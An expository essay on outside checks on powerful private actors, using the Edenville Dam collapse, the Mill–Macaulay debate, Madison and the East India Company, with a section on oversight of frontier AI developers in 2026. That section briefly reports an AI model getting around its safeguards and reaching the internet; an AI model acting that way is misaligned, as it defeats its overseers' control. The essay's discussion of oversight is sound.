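# Outside checks on powerful private actors: the arguments for them, and the problem of adding up people's interests

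## What an outside check on private power is

An outside check is a body that can investigate, delay, stop or punish the decisions of a person or company it does not answer to. Courts, licensing agencies and safety inspectors are examples. Political writers first argued for such checks on kings and parliaments. But private firms also make decisions that change the lives of people who never bought anything from them, and much of the current debate is about the companies that train the most capable AI systems.

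A dam is easier to picture than an AI company, so suppose one man owns a dam and decides how high the water stands behind it. The reservoir can have only one level at a time, and people disagree about what it should be. Farmers around the reservoir want it full in spring so they can irrigate in summer. Towns downstream want it low to leave room for floodwater. Fishermen below the dam care most about a steady flow, which suits neither the farmers nor the towns. The owner sells electricity and would like to release water when the price is high.

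The owner is the *controller*, meaning the person or small group who decides how to use a power that affects others. In an AI company, the controller is mostly the leadership. If the farmers, the towns and the fishermen elect a river board to watch the owner, the board is a *representative check*, meaning that the people affected choose its members or its members answer to them. If the state sends a dam engineer instead, that is an *expert check*, whose members are chosen for their expertise. An engineer can work out the level at which the embankment becomes dangerous, but she can't use engineering to determine how much of a harvest to give up for a fishery.

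An outside check must be independent of the company it checks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and the board publishes reasoned opinions much as a court does. But Wong points out in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that Meta also funds the board, which leaves its independence in doubt. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that such a board can improve how a company moderates speech without addressing why the company should hold that power at all. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A body that answers to the companies it sets standards for is not an outside check in the sense used here, even if it does some good. An outside check can also lose its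 independence and come to serve those it was meant to restrain, which is called *capture*. To guard against hollow audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors examine AI companies while public authorities write and enforce the rules.

### What a check can do

Checks differ most in their powers. From weakest to strongest, a river board might be able to:

1. see: enter the dam, read the gauges and demand the engineers' reports;
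2. publish: tell the valley what it found;
3. delay: make the owner wait, say until someone has reviewed a change of level;
4. block: forbid the change;
5. penalise: fine the owner, or make him pay for damage;
6. remove: take the decision away from him, by withdrawing his licence or putting someone else in charge.

The order is rough, since a ruinous fine is a stronger check than an afternoon's delay, but the difference between publishing and delaying matters a great deal. A board that can only see and publish cannot stop a decision itself and has to hope that embarrassment or public anger will. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, do not count that as control. They say control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt it while that can still change the outcome, and who must account for failing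 to do so. They also want proof, from use or testing, that the power to stop a decision works.

The Edenville Dam in Michigan failed even though its regulator had nearly every power on the list. Boyce Hydro, Lee Mueller's family business, held the licence from 2004. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses private hydroelectric dams in the United States, wanted bigger spillways, the channels that let floodwater past a dam. According to FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018), the existing ones could pass only about half of the "probable maximum flood", the worst flood that the region's weather could reasonably produce. FERC's regional engineer had told the previous owner in a letter as early as January 1999 that the spillways' capacity was the agency's primary concern.

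FERC could see what the company was doing. Its staff inspected the site, and in thirteen separate months between 2005 and 2015 they met the company and a panel of independent engineers to review the plans. Several times, the company missed its deadlines and the staff extended them. In June 2017 FERC staff issued an order with a detailed list of violations. In November they ordered the company to stop generating electricity, but in February 2018 a federal appeals court suspended part of that order, which allowed the turbines to run again. FERC revoked the licence in September 2018.

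Revoking the licence was the strongest power FERC had, but it took away much less than it sounds. Boyce Hydro lost its permission to make electricity but kept the dam, and FERC required no change to the structure. FERC's authority over the site ended with the licence and passed to the state of Michigan, whose rule for large dams required roughly the spillway capacity that Edenville already had. Boyce Hydro had objected that revocation would do nothing for the spillways and would cut off the income to pay for them. FERC found it inconceivable that the company had been unable to set any money aside in fourteen years, and the record supports FERC. But the company was right about the spillways, which were unchanged the morning after the revocation, with the same water behind them.

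On 19 May 2020, after three days of rain, the dam collapsed. The water overtopped a second dam and flooded the city of Midland, forcing thousands of people to leave temporarily and destroying 150 homes, according to PBS's *Judge signs $120 million order against former owner of failed Michigan dam*. A local body, the Four Lakes Task Force, had been about to take over the dam and had a plan to repair it. The Michigan Attorney General's *Court Establishes Facts in Edenville Dam Failure* (2022) argues that this transfer was a much faster way to make the dam safe, because forcing the owner to do the work might have taken close to a decade. This is one side's view, since the state was suing the owner at the time and had its own conduct to defend, but the fourteen years FERC spent on the dam make it somewhat more plausible.

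The power to block works against something the controller is about to do, but the danger at Edenville came from work the owner did not do. FERC could order a new spillway, but it could back the order only with threats of fines, a shutdown and revocation, and those threats did not get one built. Edenville also shows why an outside check needs to see what the controller knows. In a court motion, the state said that Boyce Hydro had determined in 2010 that the east embankment, the part that later gave way, might fail if the lake rose too high. The company drew up preliminary repair plans but never carried them out. The public learned of this only through the lawsuit, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *The State Files Motion Revealing Previously Unknown Information About Boyce Hydro* (2023). If the regulators did not know either, they could not have used any of their stronger powers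 to deal with the embankment.

### Two reasons for having one

One way to justify a check is by its consequences. A check is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, which include the staff it needs, the delay it causes and the *false stop*, a decision to block something that would have done more good than harm.

The other justification is that power over other people needs justifying even when its holder uses it well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told a United States Senate committee that "power is not self-justifying" (*Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, 2023).

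The two justifications lead to different conclusions when the owner is good at his job. Suppose he always sets the water level exactly where a wise river board would have set it. A check then prevents no harm and still has drawbacks, so the first justification gives no reason to have one, but the second still does. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that the subjects of a wise and benign dictator have good reason to overthrow him just because he is a dictator. A reader who cannot see what they would gain by overthrowing him will probably find the first justification sufficient. But the paper also argues that illegitimate power is unlikely to stay wise for long, which gives that reader a reason to want a check too. James Mill based his case for representative government on a similar prediction in 1820.

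The problem that remains under a benign dictator is called *domination*, which means being subject to a power that someone else can use at will, whether or not they use it badly. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to multinational technology companies, over which the citizens of any one country have very little counter-power.

Not all power over others justifies an outside check such as a river board. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how much the holder can do to someone, scope is how much of that person's life the power reaches, and concentration is how many people one holder has power over. The dam owner's power is narrow in scope, since it concerns little besides water, but its degree is high because in a flood it can decide whether people live or die. Power that is slight over each person can also be large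 in total. In Lazar's example, somebody can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent. No single voter has much to complain of, but the combined effect may change the result.

### Interests and preferences

Both justifications refer to people's *interests*, meaning what is good or bad for them. These can differ from their *preferences*, which are what they say they want. In 2018 the Wixom Lake Association, which spoke for people around the reservoir at Edenville, asked FERC to make sure that revocation would not spoil recreation there. The association for the next lake down feared that Boyce Hydro would lower the water. These preferences were sincere, and the people who held them also cared about the dam. Their associations began the effort to bring it into public or non-profit hands. But they had an even greater interest in an embankment that would hold,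 because Wixom Lake would disappear if the dam broke, as it later did. Nobody had told them what the company concluded in 2010.

The two can also differ for reasons other than missing information. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that a poll finds the majority's choice, which is not the same as the public interest. For example, everyone has an interest in not being harassed, but a particular threat may fall on one small group, and most people may never notice it. In the valley, a majority could vote for a water level that floods one low-lying village.

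A check should still consider what people say they want. The dam owner can also claim to know what is good for the valley, and people's stated wishes are among the few things that can count against his claim. Even if the river board knew everyone's interests perfectly, it would still have to combine them. The farmers, the towns and the fishermen could each be right about what is good for them and still need different gate settings, and the board can choose only one. Turning many people's interests or preferences into one ranking, score or decision is called *interest aggregation*. A vote does not always achieve this, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

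### Why the ordinary restraints can miss outsiders

Several groups already constrain a private firm. Customers can leave, rivals can win them over, people the firm injures can sue, and shareholders can replace its managers. Vallor accepts that market incentives help govern companies, "though far less than some economists imagine". These constraints leave obvious gaps in protection for people who are not customers.

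Only a company's customers can take their business elsewhere. A household in Midland that bought nothing from Boyce Hydro could not do this. Many of the people Cohen and Suzor call "public stakeholders" in an AI firm also have no contract to cancel. The term covers people outside the firm who are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in their use.

Competition mostly rewards what buyers notice. Keeping people downstream safe costs money, and a rival who doesn't do it can sell for less. AI companies often compete on speed. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the competitor Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. He also believes in an opposing pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told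 the companies they had turned down, which then took an interest in the practice. This may well happen, but the evidence is his own recollection. The pressure also comes from people the companies want to hire, so it does little for people who have nothing the companies want.

Liability does reach outsiders, which makes it the most promising of the four, but it comes after the harm and depends on the defendant having money. A federal judge ordered Mueller to pay Michigan about $120 million. "There isn't that kind of money anywhere," his lawyer said. The award covered damage to fisheries and freshwater mussels but nothing for homeowners or businesses, as Michigan Public (2023) explained, and the company that had owned the dam was already in bankruptcy. A court later threw out Mueller's personal bankruptcy filing, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *“Bad Faith” Bankruptcy Denied for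 Lee Mueller* (2024), which closed off one way out of the debt but didn't produce the money. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a solvent firm careful beforehand. Amodei wants to keep ordinary civil liability for careless AI companies, even those that obeyed every AI rule, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Shareholders can discipline a manager who loses their money. Vallor notes that the law gives AI executives an incentive to maximise shareholder value, too often in the short term, within whatever limits governments enforce. If harming outsiders costs the firm nothing, its owners have no financial reason to object. Boyce Hydro, a family business, had no separate body of shareholders to persuade.

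### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. In the United States at the end of 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models. All five and the chip maker Nvidia have signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the signatories agreed on 3 December that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety.

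People now ask who can check these firms partly because the firms have begun to say that AI could get beyond human control. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI development, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* described. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and it said it had lost ground to competitors as a result. These delays were real, but the companies imposed them on themselves and could lift them too. In April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) had rated such companies' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability, because the companies reported on themselves and nobody outside verified the reports. That rating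 is partly out of date, since Anthropic has now begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But outsiders' ability to see what the companies do has improved faster than their power to stop it, and in October Rosenbacke and colleagues still found that at most AI laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". A month later Amodei proposed a law that would let a public authority block the training or release of a model, including Anthropic's own.

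## James Mill's 1820 argument for checking rulers, and Macaulay's reply

James Mill was a Scottish writer and an ally of Jeremy Bentham, who held that laws should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. In 1819 Mill took a post at the East India Company, a chartered company that ruled much of India. The next year he published *Government*, an essay in a supplement to the Encyclopaedia Britannica. In it he tries to prove that anyone with unchecked power over others will use it against them, and he works out what sort of check would prevent this. He writes about kings and aristocrats, but he says that calling a man a king does not change his nature, so the same reasoning would apply to a man who owns a dam.

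### The argument in steps

For Mill, the business of government is to increase the pleasures and reduce the pains that people get from one another. His argument runs as follows:

1. Most of what people want is scarce, and somebody has to work to produce it.
2. A person who wants something has a motive to take it from anyone weaker who has it.
3. People therefore join together for protection and give a small number of them the power to protect everyone. This is government.
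4. The members of a government are people too. They have the same motive to take from others, and now they also have the power.
5. So every reason for having a government is also a reason for having "securities" against its members.
6. Only the community as a whole has no motive to misgovern itself, but a whole community is too large to do the work of governing.
7. The community must therefore choose representatives who can check the government.
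8. Representatives will also abuse their power if they can, so their interests have to be the same as the community's. Short terms of office bring this about.
9. The voters must share the community's interests as well, or they will choose representatives who serve only the voters.

Mill takes seriously the reply that a ruler who plunders his subjects will eventually have enough, and will then protect them in keeping the rest. If so, there should be as few rulers as possible, because satisfying one man takes less than satisfying several hundred. Mill notes that Thomas Hobbes also preferred absolute monarchy to aristocracy.

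Mill answers that rulers want power as well as goods. He defines power as security that other people will act according to one's will. Other people's actions are the main means of getting anything, so a ruler always has a reason to want more people to obey him, and to obey him more exactly. The ruler can get obedience through rewards or fear. He has to take the rewards from somebody, so if he wants unlimited obedience, he has a motive to take without limit. Fear works only if people expect punishment for every failure to obey, which gives him a motive for constant cruelty. Mill admits that a shepherd might stop at some point, since his sheep will not rebel and terror would not make them obey him better. But people can resist, and terror does make them more obedient. Mill concludes that unchecked rulers will leave their subjects only enough to survive on and keep them in intense fear.

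Mill's argument is mostly deductive, but he gives one piece of evidence that is still persuasive. English gentlemen, whom he considers a favourable example of civilised people, owned slaves in the West Indies and treated them with a cruelty that horrified people in England. He argues that other people with power share these men's motives. The example shows how badly respectable people can behave when they have almost complete power over others, but it does not show that every ruler will behave this way, since few rulers have owned their subjects.

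Mill's objections to direct democracy are practical and don't concern the motives of the people taking part. If the whole community met whenever there was public business, nobody would have time to work. A very large meeting also cannot deliberate, because too many people want to speak and they inflame one another. Mill notes that even a benefit club, whose members pool money against hard times, leaves its affairs to a committee.

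### The two conditions for a checking body

For Mill, a checking body must first have more power than the rulers could use to get their way, even if they joined forces. By this standard, the federal regulator at Edenville was too weak, because even its strongest power left the owner in possession of the dam.

The other condition is *identity of interests*, meaning that the people who do the checking gain and lose from the same things as the community. This is needed because a body strong enough to stop a king is also strong enough to plunder people in his place. Mill and his allies used the term *sinister interest* for an interest that a few people can serve at the community's expense, and Mill expects representatives to have one like anybody else.

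Mill cannot make the representatives weaker, because then they could not check the government. He therefore limits how long they hold power. A representative may gain from a bad law while in office, but he has to live under it as an ordinary member of the community once he leaves. The shorter his term, the less he can gain and the longer he has to put up with the result. Mill wants terms no longer than the work requires. He allows any number of re-elections, since an experienced representative is more useful and still has to face the voters. He rejects punishment as an alternative because a court would need to define the offence and have proof of it, and people can do a great deal to abuse power in ways that can't be defined or proved.

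The effect of short terms depends on what representatives return to after they leave office. A member of the river board who expects to go back to a farm below the dam has a reason to care about the water level. If she instead expects a well-paid job with the dam's owner, a short term gives her a reason to please him quickly.

Mill also asks how much of the community needs to have the vote. He argues in words, but his reasoning can be written as a formula. Suppose the voters are a fraction *p* of the community, and they can take an amount *b* from each person who has no vote. If they share the proceeds equally, each voter gains *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Each gains a little less than *b* if slightly more than half the community votes, half of *b* if two thirds vote, and nine times *b* if a tenth vote. Mill concludes that a majority would have little to gain from oppressing the rest, and would probably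 gain more from good government.

### Can a community have an interest against itself?

Mill suspects everyone who holds power except the community, which he says "can have no sinister interest" against itself. The community can make mistakes, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that people wish for their own misery.

Mill uses this premise to argue that a check that shares the community's interests is safe, and to answer people who think ordinary voters too ignorant to choose well. Even if voters often mistake their interests, he says, they will sometimes act well by accident, and education can correct their mistakes. Education cannot correct a ruler who gains from governing badly, because he will go on gaining however much he learns. Mill adds that those who call the people incapable are often those who would lose power if the people were capable, so their testimony deserves suspicion. These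 are good points about ignorance, but they do not help when voters understand their own interests and those interests conflict.

"The community" can mean everybody taken together or the people whose votes decide a question. Even if it is absurd to say that everybody wants to harm everybody, 60 people could want to harm the other 40. If the farmers around a reservoir outvote the fishermen below it, the farmers get what they want and the fishermen lose, without anyone having made a mistake. Mill admits in his own calculation that a majority would have some interest in oppressing a minority, so he needs evidence that this interest is always small, and he gives none.

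He has a similar difficulty when he decides who can do without a vote. He says people can be left out if their interests are "indisputably included" in those of others. He includes children in this group, and also women, because he takes the interests of almost all women to be involved in those of their fathers or husbands. He then supposes a voting age of forty for men and finds no great danger in it, because most older men have sons and care about them. He only supposes this age limit in the essay, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* treats it as something he publicly advocated.

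William Thompson answered him in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson argued that Mill's premises implied the widest possible vote, not the exclusion of half of humanity. Mill held that people are the best judges of their own interests, and that anyone with unchecked power over another will abuse it. Fathers and husbands had a great deal of power over women, so if Mill was right, they would abuse it and women needed the vote as protection. Mill's son, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, later called the passage on women the worst paragraph his father ever wrote.

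The exclusion matters beyond the question of women's votes because anyone who wants to avoid a check can say that other people's interests are already included in his own. The dam owner can say that he prospers only when the valley does. Mill would have rejected this claim from a king, but he gives no test to show why a husband's claim is different.

### Macaulay's attack

Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked the essay in three articles in the *Edinburgh Review* in March, June and October 1829, which appear in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches of Lord Macaulay, Vol. 2*. As a Whig, he favoured moderate reform of Parliament and feared that Mill's followers would discredit it. He wants to show that Mill has proved nothing about either monarchy or democracy. He says he does not mean to defend monarchy or to show that democracy is bad.

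Macaulay objects mainly to the claim that people always act from self-interest, which he says can mean two things. It may mean only that people do what they prefer to do. That is true both of a man who goes without dinner to save a shilling and of a man who risks his life to save an enemy, so it cannot be used to predict what a king will do. Or it may mean that people pursue only the sort of gain they can get by robbing and oppressing others. That could be used to predict what a king will do, but it is false. Macaulay accuses Mill of getting the reader to agree to the first claim and then reasoning from the second.

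To show how little such reasoning proves, Macaulay uses it to derive the opposite conclusion. In another essay, Mill had written that hardly anyone can bear the strong disapproval of other people, and that people disapprove of whatever hurts them. Macaulay argues:

- No ruler will do what causes himself pain.
- The people's disapproval causes a ruler pain.
- Whatever hurts the people makes them disapprove.
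- Therefore no ruler will do anything that hurts the people.

Neither Macaulay nor anyone else believes this. He argues that people can satisfy some desires only by hurting others and other desires only by pleasing them, so a theorist who considers just one kind can prove anything. How rulers behave depends on how strong each kind of desire is in a given place, and finding that out requires evidence. Mill had mentioned that the Danes lived under an absolute king and were as well governed as anybody in Europe. Because such examples conflicted with others, he chose to reason from human nature instead. Macaulay replies that if a theory implies that the Danes must be badly governed, and they are not, something is wrong with the theory.

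Macaulay also doubts that short terms would work if people were as Mill describes them. Once elected, representatives become a small group with power, and they could extend their term from one year to ten, or to life. Another body could forbid this, but then someone would have to check that body too. Macaulay thinks the danger is not real, because legislators fear resistance and disgrace. He was too confident, since in 1716 Parliament had extended the maximum term of the sitting House of Commons from three years to seven. His objection to Mill is still good, because it shows that a time limit needs something outside the representatives to enforce it.

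Macaulay's most important objection for the problem of adding up interests is about property. Mill's calculation assumes that voters could take roughly the same amount from each person they oppressed. Macaulay imagines a thousand men who have £10 each. If 990 of them robbed the other ten, they would have £100 to share, or about two shillings each, which is hardly worth the trouble. If the ten had £100,000 each instead, the 990 would share £1 million, or about £1,010 each, a hundred times what each had before. The majority is the same size in both cases, but it has a much greater interest in robbing the minority in the second.

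This shows that a majority's interests can differ from the community's, but not that a poor majority will in fact rob the rich. Countries where every adult can vote have often taxed the rich heavily but have mostly not stripped them of everything they own. The prediction that the poor would rob the rich follows from Mill's premises about human nature, as Macaulay keeps insisting, so its failure counts against Mill.

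Macaulay then extends the objection to people who are not yet born. Each generation can use things up at the expense of the next, much as an aristocracy can live at the expense of the poor. Even if everyone alive could vote and they all agreed, they might still leave their descendants worse off. Elections cannot remove this problem, because those descendants cannot vote in them.

Macaulay also mocks Mill's treatment of women. If men can be trusted with power over women because they love them and would be ashamed to mistreat them, then affection and shame do restrain people who have power, and they might restrain a king too. Mill therefore has no good way to keep both his view of human nature and his exclusion of women from the vote.

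Mill ends by predicting that the poor would follow the advice of the educated "middle rank" when they voted. Macaulay asks why, in that case, the middle rank should not govern. He argues that it will govern well if its interests are the same as the people's, and give bad advice if they are different. But Macaulay then makes a very similar mistake. He says that if his own reasoning is right, the higher and middling orders are "the natural representatives of the human race" because they share the interests of future generations, but he offers no more proof of this than Mill offered for his claim that a wife's interests are included in her husband's.

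### The defence, and Mill's own reply

The *Westminster Review*, the journal of Bentham's followers, published two replies to Macaulay. Macaulay thought Bentham had written the first, until Bentham denied it in the newspapers. Liberty Fund's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government* attributes it to T. Perronet Thompson, who is not the William Thompson of the *Appeal*. Macaulay quotes both replies at length and answers them.

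The reviewer admits that a few people with unchecked power have behaved well, but argues that nobody would hire wolves as nurses because a wolf once fed Romulus and Remus. Macaulay says that he would keep the wolf out of the nursery too. He objects that Mill claimed to have a proof, and a single exception refutes a proof, just as one triangle that broke Pythagoras's theorem would refute the theorem. He is right about the logic, but deciding whether to check a ruler does not require a proof, and the two writers hardly differ on that decision. Macaulay even says that well-governed Denmark would be better off with a constitution.

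The reviewer and Macaulay differ more about reputation. The reviewer says that no man cares for the good opinion of people he is used to wronging, and that a slave-driver worries no more about his slaves' opinion of him than a diner does about the oysters'. Macaulay replies that this assumes what it should prove, since the question is whether the desire to be liked would stop a ruler from wronging people in the first place. He adds that even a hardened ruler may be sensitive about some things. Louis XV ignored his subjects' contempt for years, but a rumour that he bathed in human blood nearly drove him mad. Macaulay's reply answers the general claim, but the reviewer is still right that shame protects some people better than others. It gives the least protection to people whom the controller never meets and whose opinion his friends do not share.

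On property, the reviewer says the poor have never combined to plunder the rich, and that history mostly records the opposite. He also thinks a majority would not plunder the rich, because everyone hopes to become rich. Macaulay answers that the poor had hardly ever governed, so their restraint under other people's rule is little evidence of what they would do with power. This is a fair answer in 1829, but it means neither side had much evidence.

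The reviewer abandons Mill's position on women. He asks why they should not vote, and sees no more difficulty in their voting for Parliament than for a director of the East India Company. This removes the inconsistency Thompson had found, though a parliament chosen by all adults would still have majorities and minorities.

The second reply is that Macaulay has misread the essay, because Mill claimed only that rulers will go to extremes when "nothing checks" them. Macaulay compares this to the law that a moving ball will roll for ever unless something stops it. The law is true, but predicting where a real ball will stop requires knowing about friction. Similarly, a useful theory of government would have to identify what checks already exist and how strong they are.

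Macaulay then argues that every ruler faces some check, because every ruler depends on other people's obedience. Napoleon could not have cut off one person's head in each house in Paris without his army's help, and his army would not have let him do the same to the soldiers. Only a king with Aladdin's lamp, whose genie did everything for him, would have unchecked power. Macaulay compares constitutions to paper money, which is useful only if something backs it, because an elected assembly is powerless if nobody will defend it.

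This is a gap in Mill's essay, but Macaulay's reassurance applies only to power that depends on the cooperation of the people it affects, or at least of many others. A dam owner can have power over the town downstream with only a few employees and a large body of water. He does not need the town to obey him, so it has nothing to withhold from him.

The reviewer also claims that a perfectly wise ruler would find that his own happiness lay in promoting everyone's, because he might be punished for governing badly. Macaulay points out that Mill's whole argument depends on rulers' interests conflicting with those of their subjects. If the conflict comes only from a ruler's miscalculation, he needs better information more than a check.

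Mill replied late and indirectly, in a text that Liberty Fund dates to 1835. Another Whig, Sir James Mackintosh, had borrowed Macaulay's arguments in a book on ethics, and Mill answered both men by attacking Mackintosh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he repeated that self-interest is the main motive of all people, if not the only one, and that good government therefore requires representatives whose interests are identical to the voters'. He also included a good deal of abuse. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that this refutes the criticism, and Mill's reply doesn't seem to answer the objection about majorities.

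John Stuart Mill thought his father should have told Macaulay that he was writing an argument for parliamentary reform, not a scientific treatise. James Mill could hardly have said this, since he believed that only a scientific theory could justify a reform. But his son's suggestion leads to a better version of the argument.

### What is left of the argument

Liberty Fund describes Mill's essay as a worst-case model of government and compares it with the philosopher David Hume's maxim that a constitution should treat every man as a knave. On this reading, Mill need not claim that all rulers are predators. People lock their doors because they know that some people steal but can't tell in advance who will.

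On this reading, Mill's first five steps hold in a weaker form. Some people who get power will abuse it, and nobody can reliably identify them beforehand, so the reasons for having a government are also reasons for checking it. A good king of Denmark is no longer a counterexample, because his successor may be worse. But Mill's argument is no longer certain, so he can't conclude that a check is always worth its drawbacks. Macaulay's comparison with policing seems right here. A sensible magistrate finds out where thefts happen and sends most of his officers there, although he might like to see one occasionally even in a respectable street.

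Some rulers want admiration more than obedience, and some are lazy, so it is not true of all rulers that they can never be satisfied. It is still reasonable to worry that any particular ruler never will be, since a desire for control can grow as the ruler gains the means to satisfy it.

Mill's requirement that a check have enough power still holds, almost unchanged. Macaulay said it admitted of no dispute, and his point about paper money improves on it by adding that the power has to exist in practice, not only in a document.

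Anyone who suspects all rulers must also suspect a voting majority, because a majority rules. Mill therefore can't exempt the community from suspicion, and identity of interests can only be a matter of degree. A checking body is still safer when its members share more of the affected people's interests, and short terms can help with this if someone else enforces them.

*Government* even offers some evidence that a check can work without Mill's condition. Mill says that the attention of the English public had greatly restrained West Indian slave owners for thirty years. Enslaved people did not choose the English public, could not remove it, and did not share its interests. By Mill's account, its attention still did them some good. But they remained enslaved, which suggests that such a check may miss a great deal when the people it protects have no say in it.

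### Madison's answer

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the United States Constitution, worried about majorities more than thirty years before Mill's essay. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), he describes a *faction* as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or to the lasting interests of the community. He thinks the most common source of faction is the unequal distribution of property. He argues that a government could remove factions by abolishing liberty, which would be worse than the problem, or by giving everybody the same opinions and interests, which is impossible.

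Madison therefore tries to limit the damage. Voters can outvote a minority faction, but not one that is itself the majority. His remedy is a large republic. A large country contains many different interests, so any one of them is less likely to include most of the voters, and such a majority would find it harder to organise. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), he applies a similar idea to the government itself. Elections are the main control on it, but he wants further precautions. He writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," so he divides power among several branches and gives the people in each a personal motive to resist the others.

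Mill's argument requires the community to have a common interest and a body that shares it. Madison instead assumes that interests will conflict, and he wants each to be strong enough to stop the others from getting everything.

Mill objects to this kind of arrangement, although he directs the objection at defenders of the British constitution, who said that the king, the lords and the people balanced one another. He replies that any two of them would combine to "swallow up the third", and that the king and the lords would naturally combine against the people. He makes the same objection to Lord Liverpool's theory, put forward in a 1793 speech, that Parliament should represent landowners, merchants and the professions separately. Mill calls such groups clubs. Each would have a sinister interest, and despite many disagreements they would soon find a common one at the expense of everybody outside.

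Macaulay answers Mill's point about the balance well. If every law needs the consent of all three parties, two of them cannot outvote the third. An alliance to plunder somebody is also unstable, because one ally usually gains more than the other, who then becomes jealous and changes sides. Kings have often sided with the people against the nobles. Mill also contradicts himself by saying both that a king and an aristocracy would combine against the people and that they could not share power without one of them taking all of it.

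Mill's point about the clubs is harder to answer, because it concerns people who have no place in the balance. Suppose the farmers, the towns and the fishermen each have a veto on the river board, so that none of them can sacrifice another. All three may still agree on a plan that floods a village with no seat on the board, since none of them has a reason to object. Madison's large republic makes it harder for those with power to reach such agreements, but it does not protect people like the villagers.

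Vetoes also make it harder to act, even when the danger comes from leaving things as they are, as it did at Edenville. The board also can't use a balance of interests to work out which water level is best for the valley. The balance lets the groups bargain, and the result depends on who has a veto and what happens if they fail to agree. Madison's design doesn't need a single measure of everyone's interests, which is an advantage because economists later proved that voting rules cannot always provide one.

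Both designs start from a community whose members can at least vote, or belong to a group that can defend itself. Mill saw that people outside the community were in a different position. He says that a community never intends its own harm, but grants in the same passage that it may intend to harm another. On his own premises, a British Parliament with exactly the same interests as British voters would give no protection to the people his employer governed in India.

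## The East India Company under Parliament's control

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company, James Mill's future employer, on 31 December 1600 so that a group of London merchants could trade with Asia, not govern it. Ilbert (1922) explains in *The Government of India* that the charter gave the Company a monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. The Company could also make rules and punish people who broke them, but these powers were much like those of an ordinary town corporation. Ilbert thinks the monopoly was reasonable at the time because traders in Asia had to negotiate with princes and fight off European rivals, which a merchant could not do alone.

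The Company became a government by winning wars. Its victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 made it the strongest power in Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Its shareholders, known as proprietors, still elected directors in London as if it were only a business. Its officials in Bengal, months away by sea, took presents from Indian rulers and traded on their own account. A famine that began in 1769 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps millions, while the Company kept collecting revenue. By 1772 the Company was short of money and asked the British government for a loan, which gave Parliament a chance to set conditions.

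### What Parliament could and could not do

Parliament first intervened directly in the government of India with the Regulating Act of 1773. It put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, created a Supreme Court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue, war and administration. The Act did not let ministers give the Company orders.

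Oversight from London also depended on what officials in India wrote down. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Edmund Burke, a Whig member of Parliament who had spent years investigating the Company, describes how easily officials could stop keeping full records. Members of the Company's provincial councils in Bengal had to record their reasons and disagreements, so a diligent reader in London could form some idea of what was going on. The directors had forbidden any change to this system without their consent, but Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, abolished it and gave the work to a committee in Calcutta, under instructions that members need not record dissents. Accounts that used to fill volumes shrank to a few headings on a single sheet.

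The Supreme Court also did harm. In 1775 it had Nandakumar, a Bengali official, hanged for forgery, a few months after he had accused Hastings of taking bribes. Historians still disagree about whether Hastings had a hand in the prosecution. Burke was sure that he did, and added that no Indian had complained about the governors since. Even if the timing was a coincidence, the hanging probably discouraged others in Bengal from giving evidence.

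In 1783 Charles James Fox, a leading minister, proposed a much stronger check. His India Bill would have handed the Company's government to seven commissioners, named by Parliament for four years and removable by either House. Burke thought four years too short, if anything, because reformers who had to confront rich men with friends at court needed to know that nobody could have them quietly dismissed. James Mill, by contrast, would later want short terms to keep representatives honest. Burke agreed that the old directors, if they stayed, should have as little time as possible.

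The bill would have let Parliament remove the Company's rulers, but it would also have let Fox's party choose the first commissioners, and his opponents saw the bill as a grab for jobs. The Commons passed it, but the House of Lords rejected it (Banglapedia, *Pitt's India Act, 1784*) after King George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy.

After replacing Fox's coalition, William Pitt the Younger passed a milder version of its bill in 1784. It created a Board of Control of up to six privy councillors, mostly ministers. According to the summary in *1784 India Act*, the Board saw all the Company's papers and issued orders that the directors had to obey in practice. In an emergency it could send orders straight to India. The Company still appointed its officials, although the king could veto or remove them, so the Board could decide policy but had to rely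 on people it had not chosen to carry it out.

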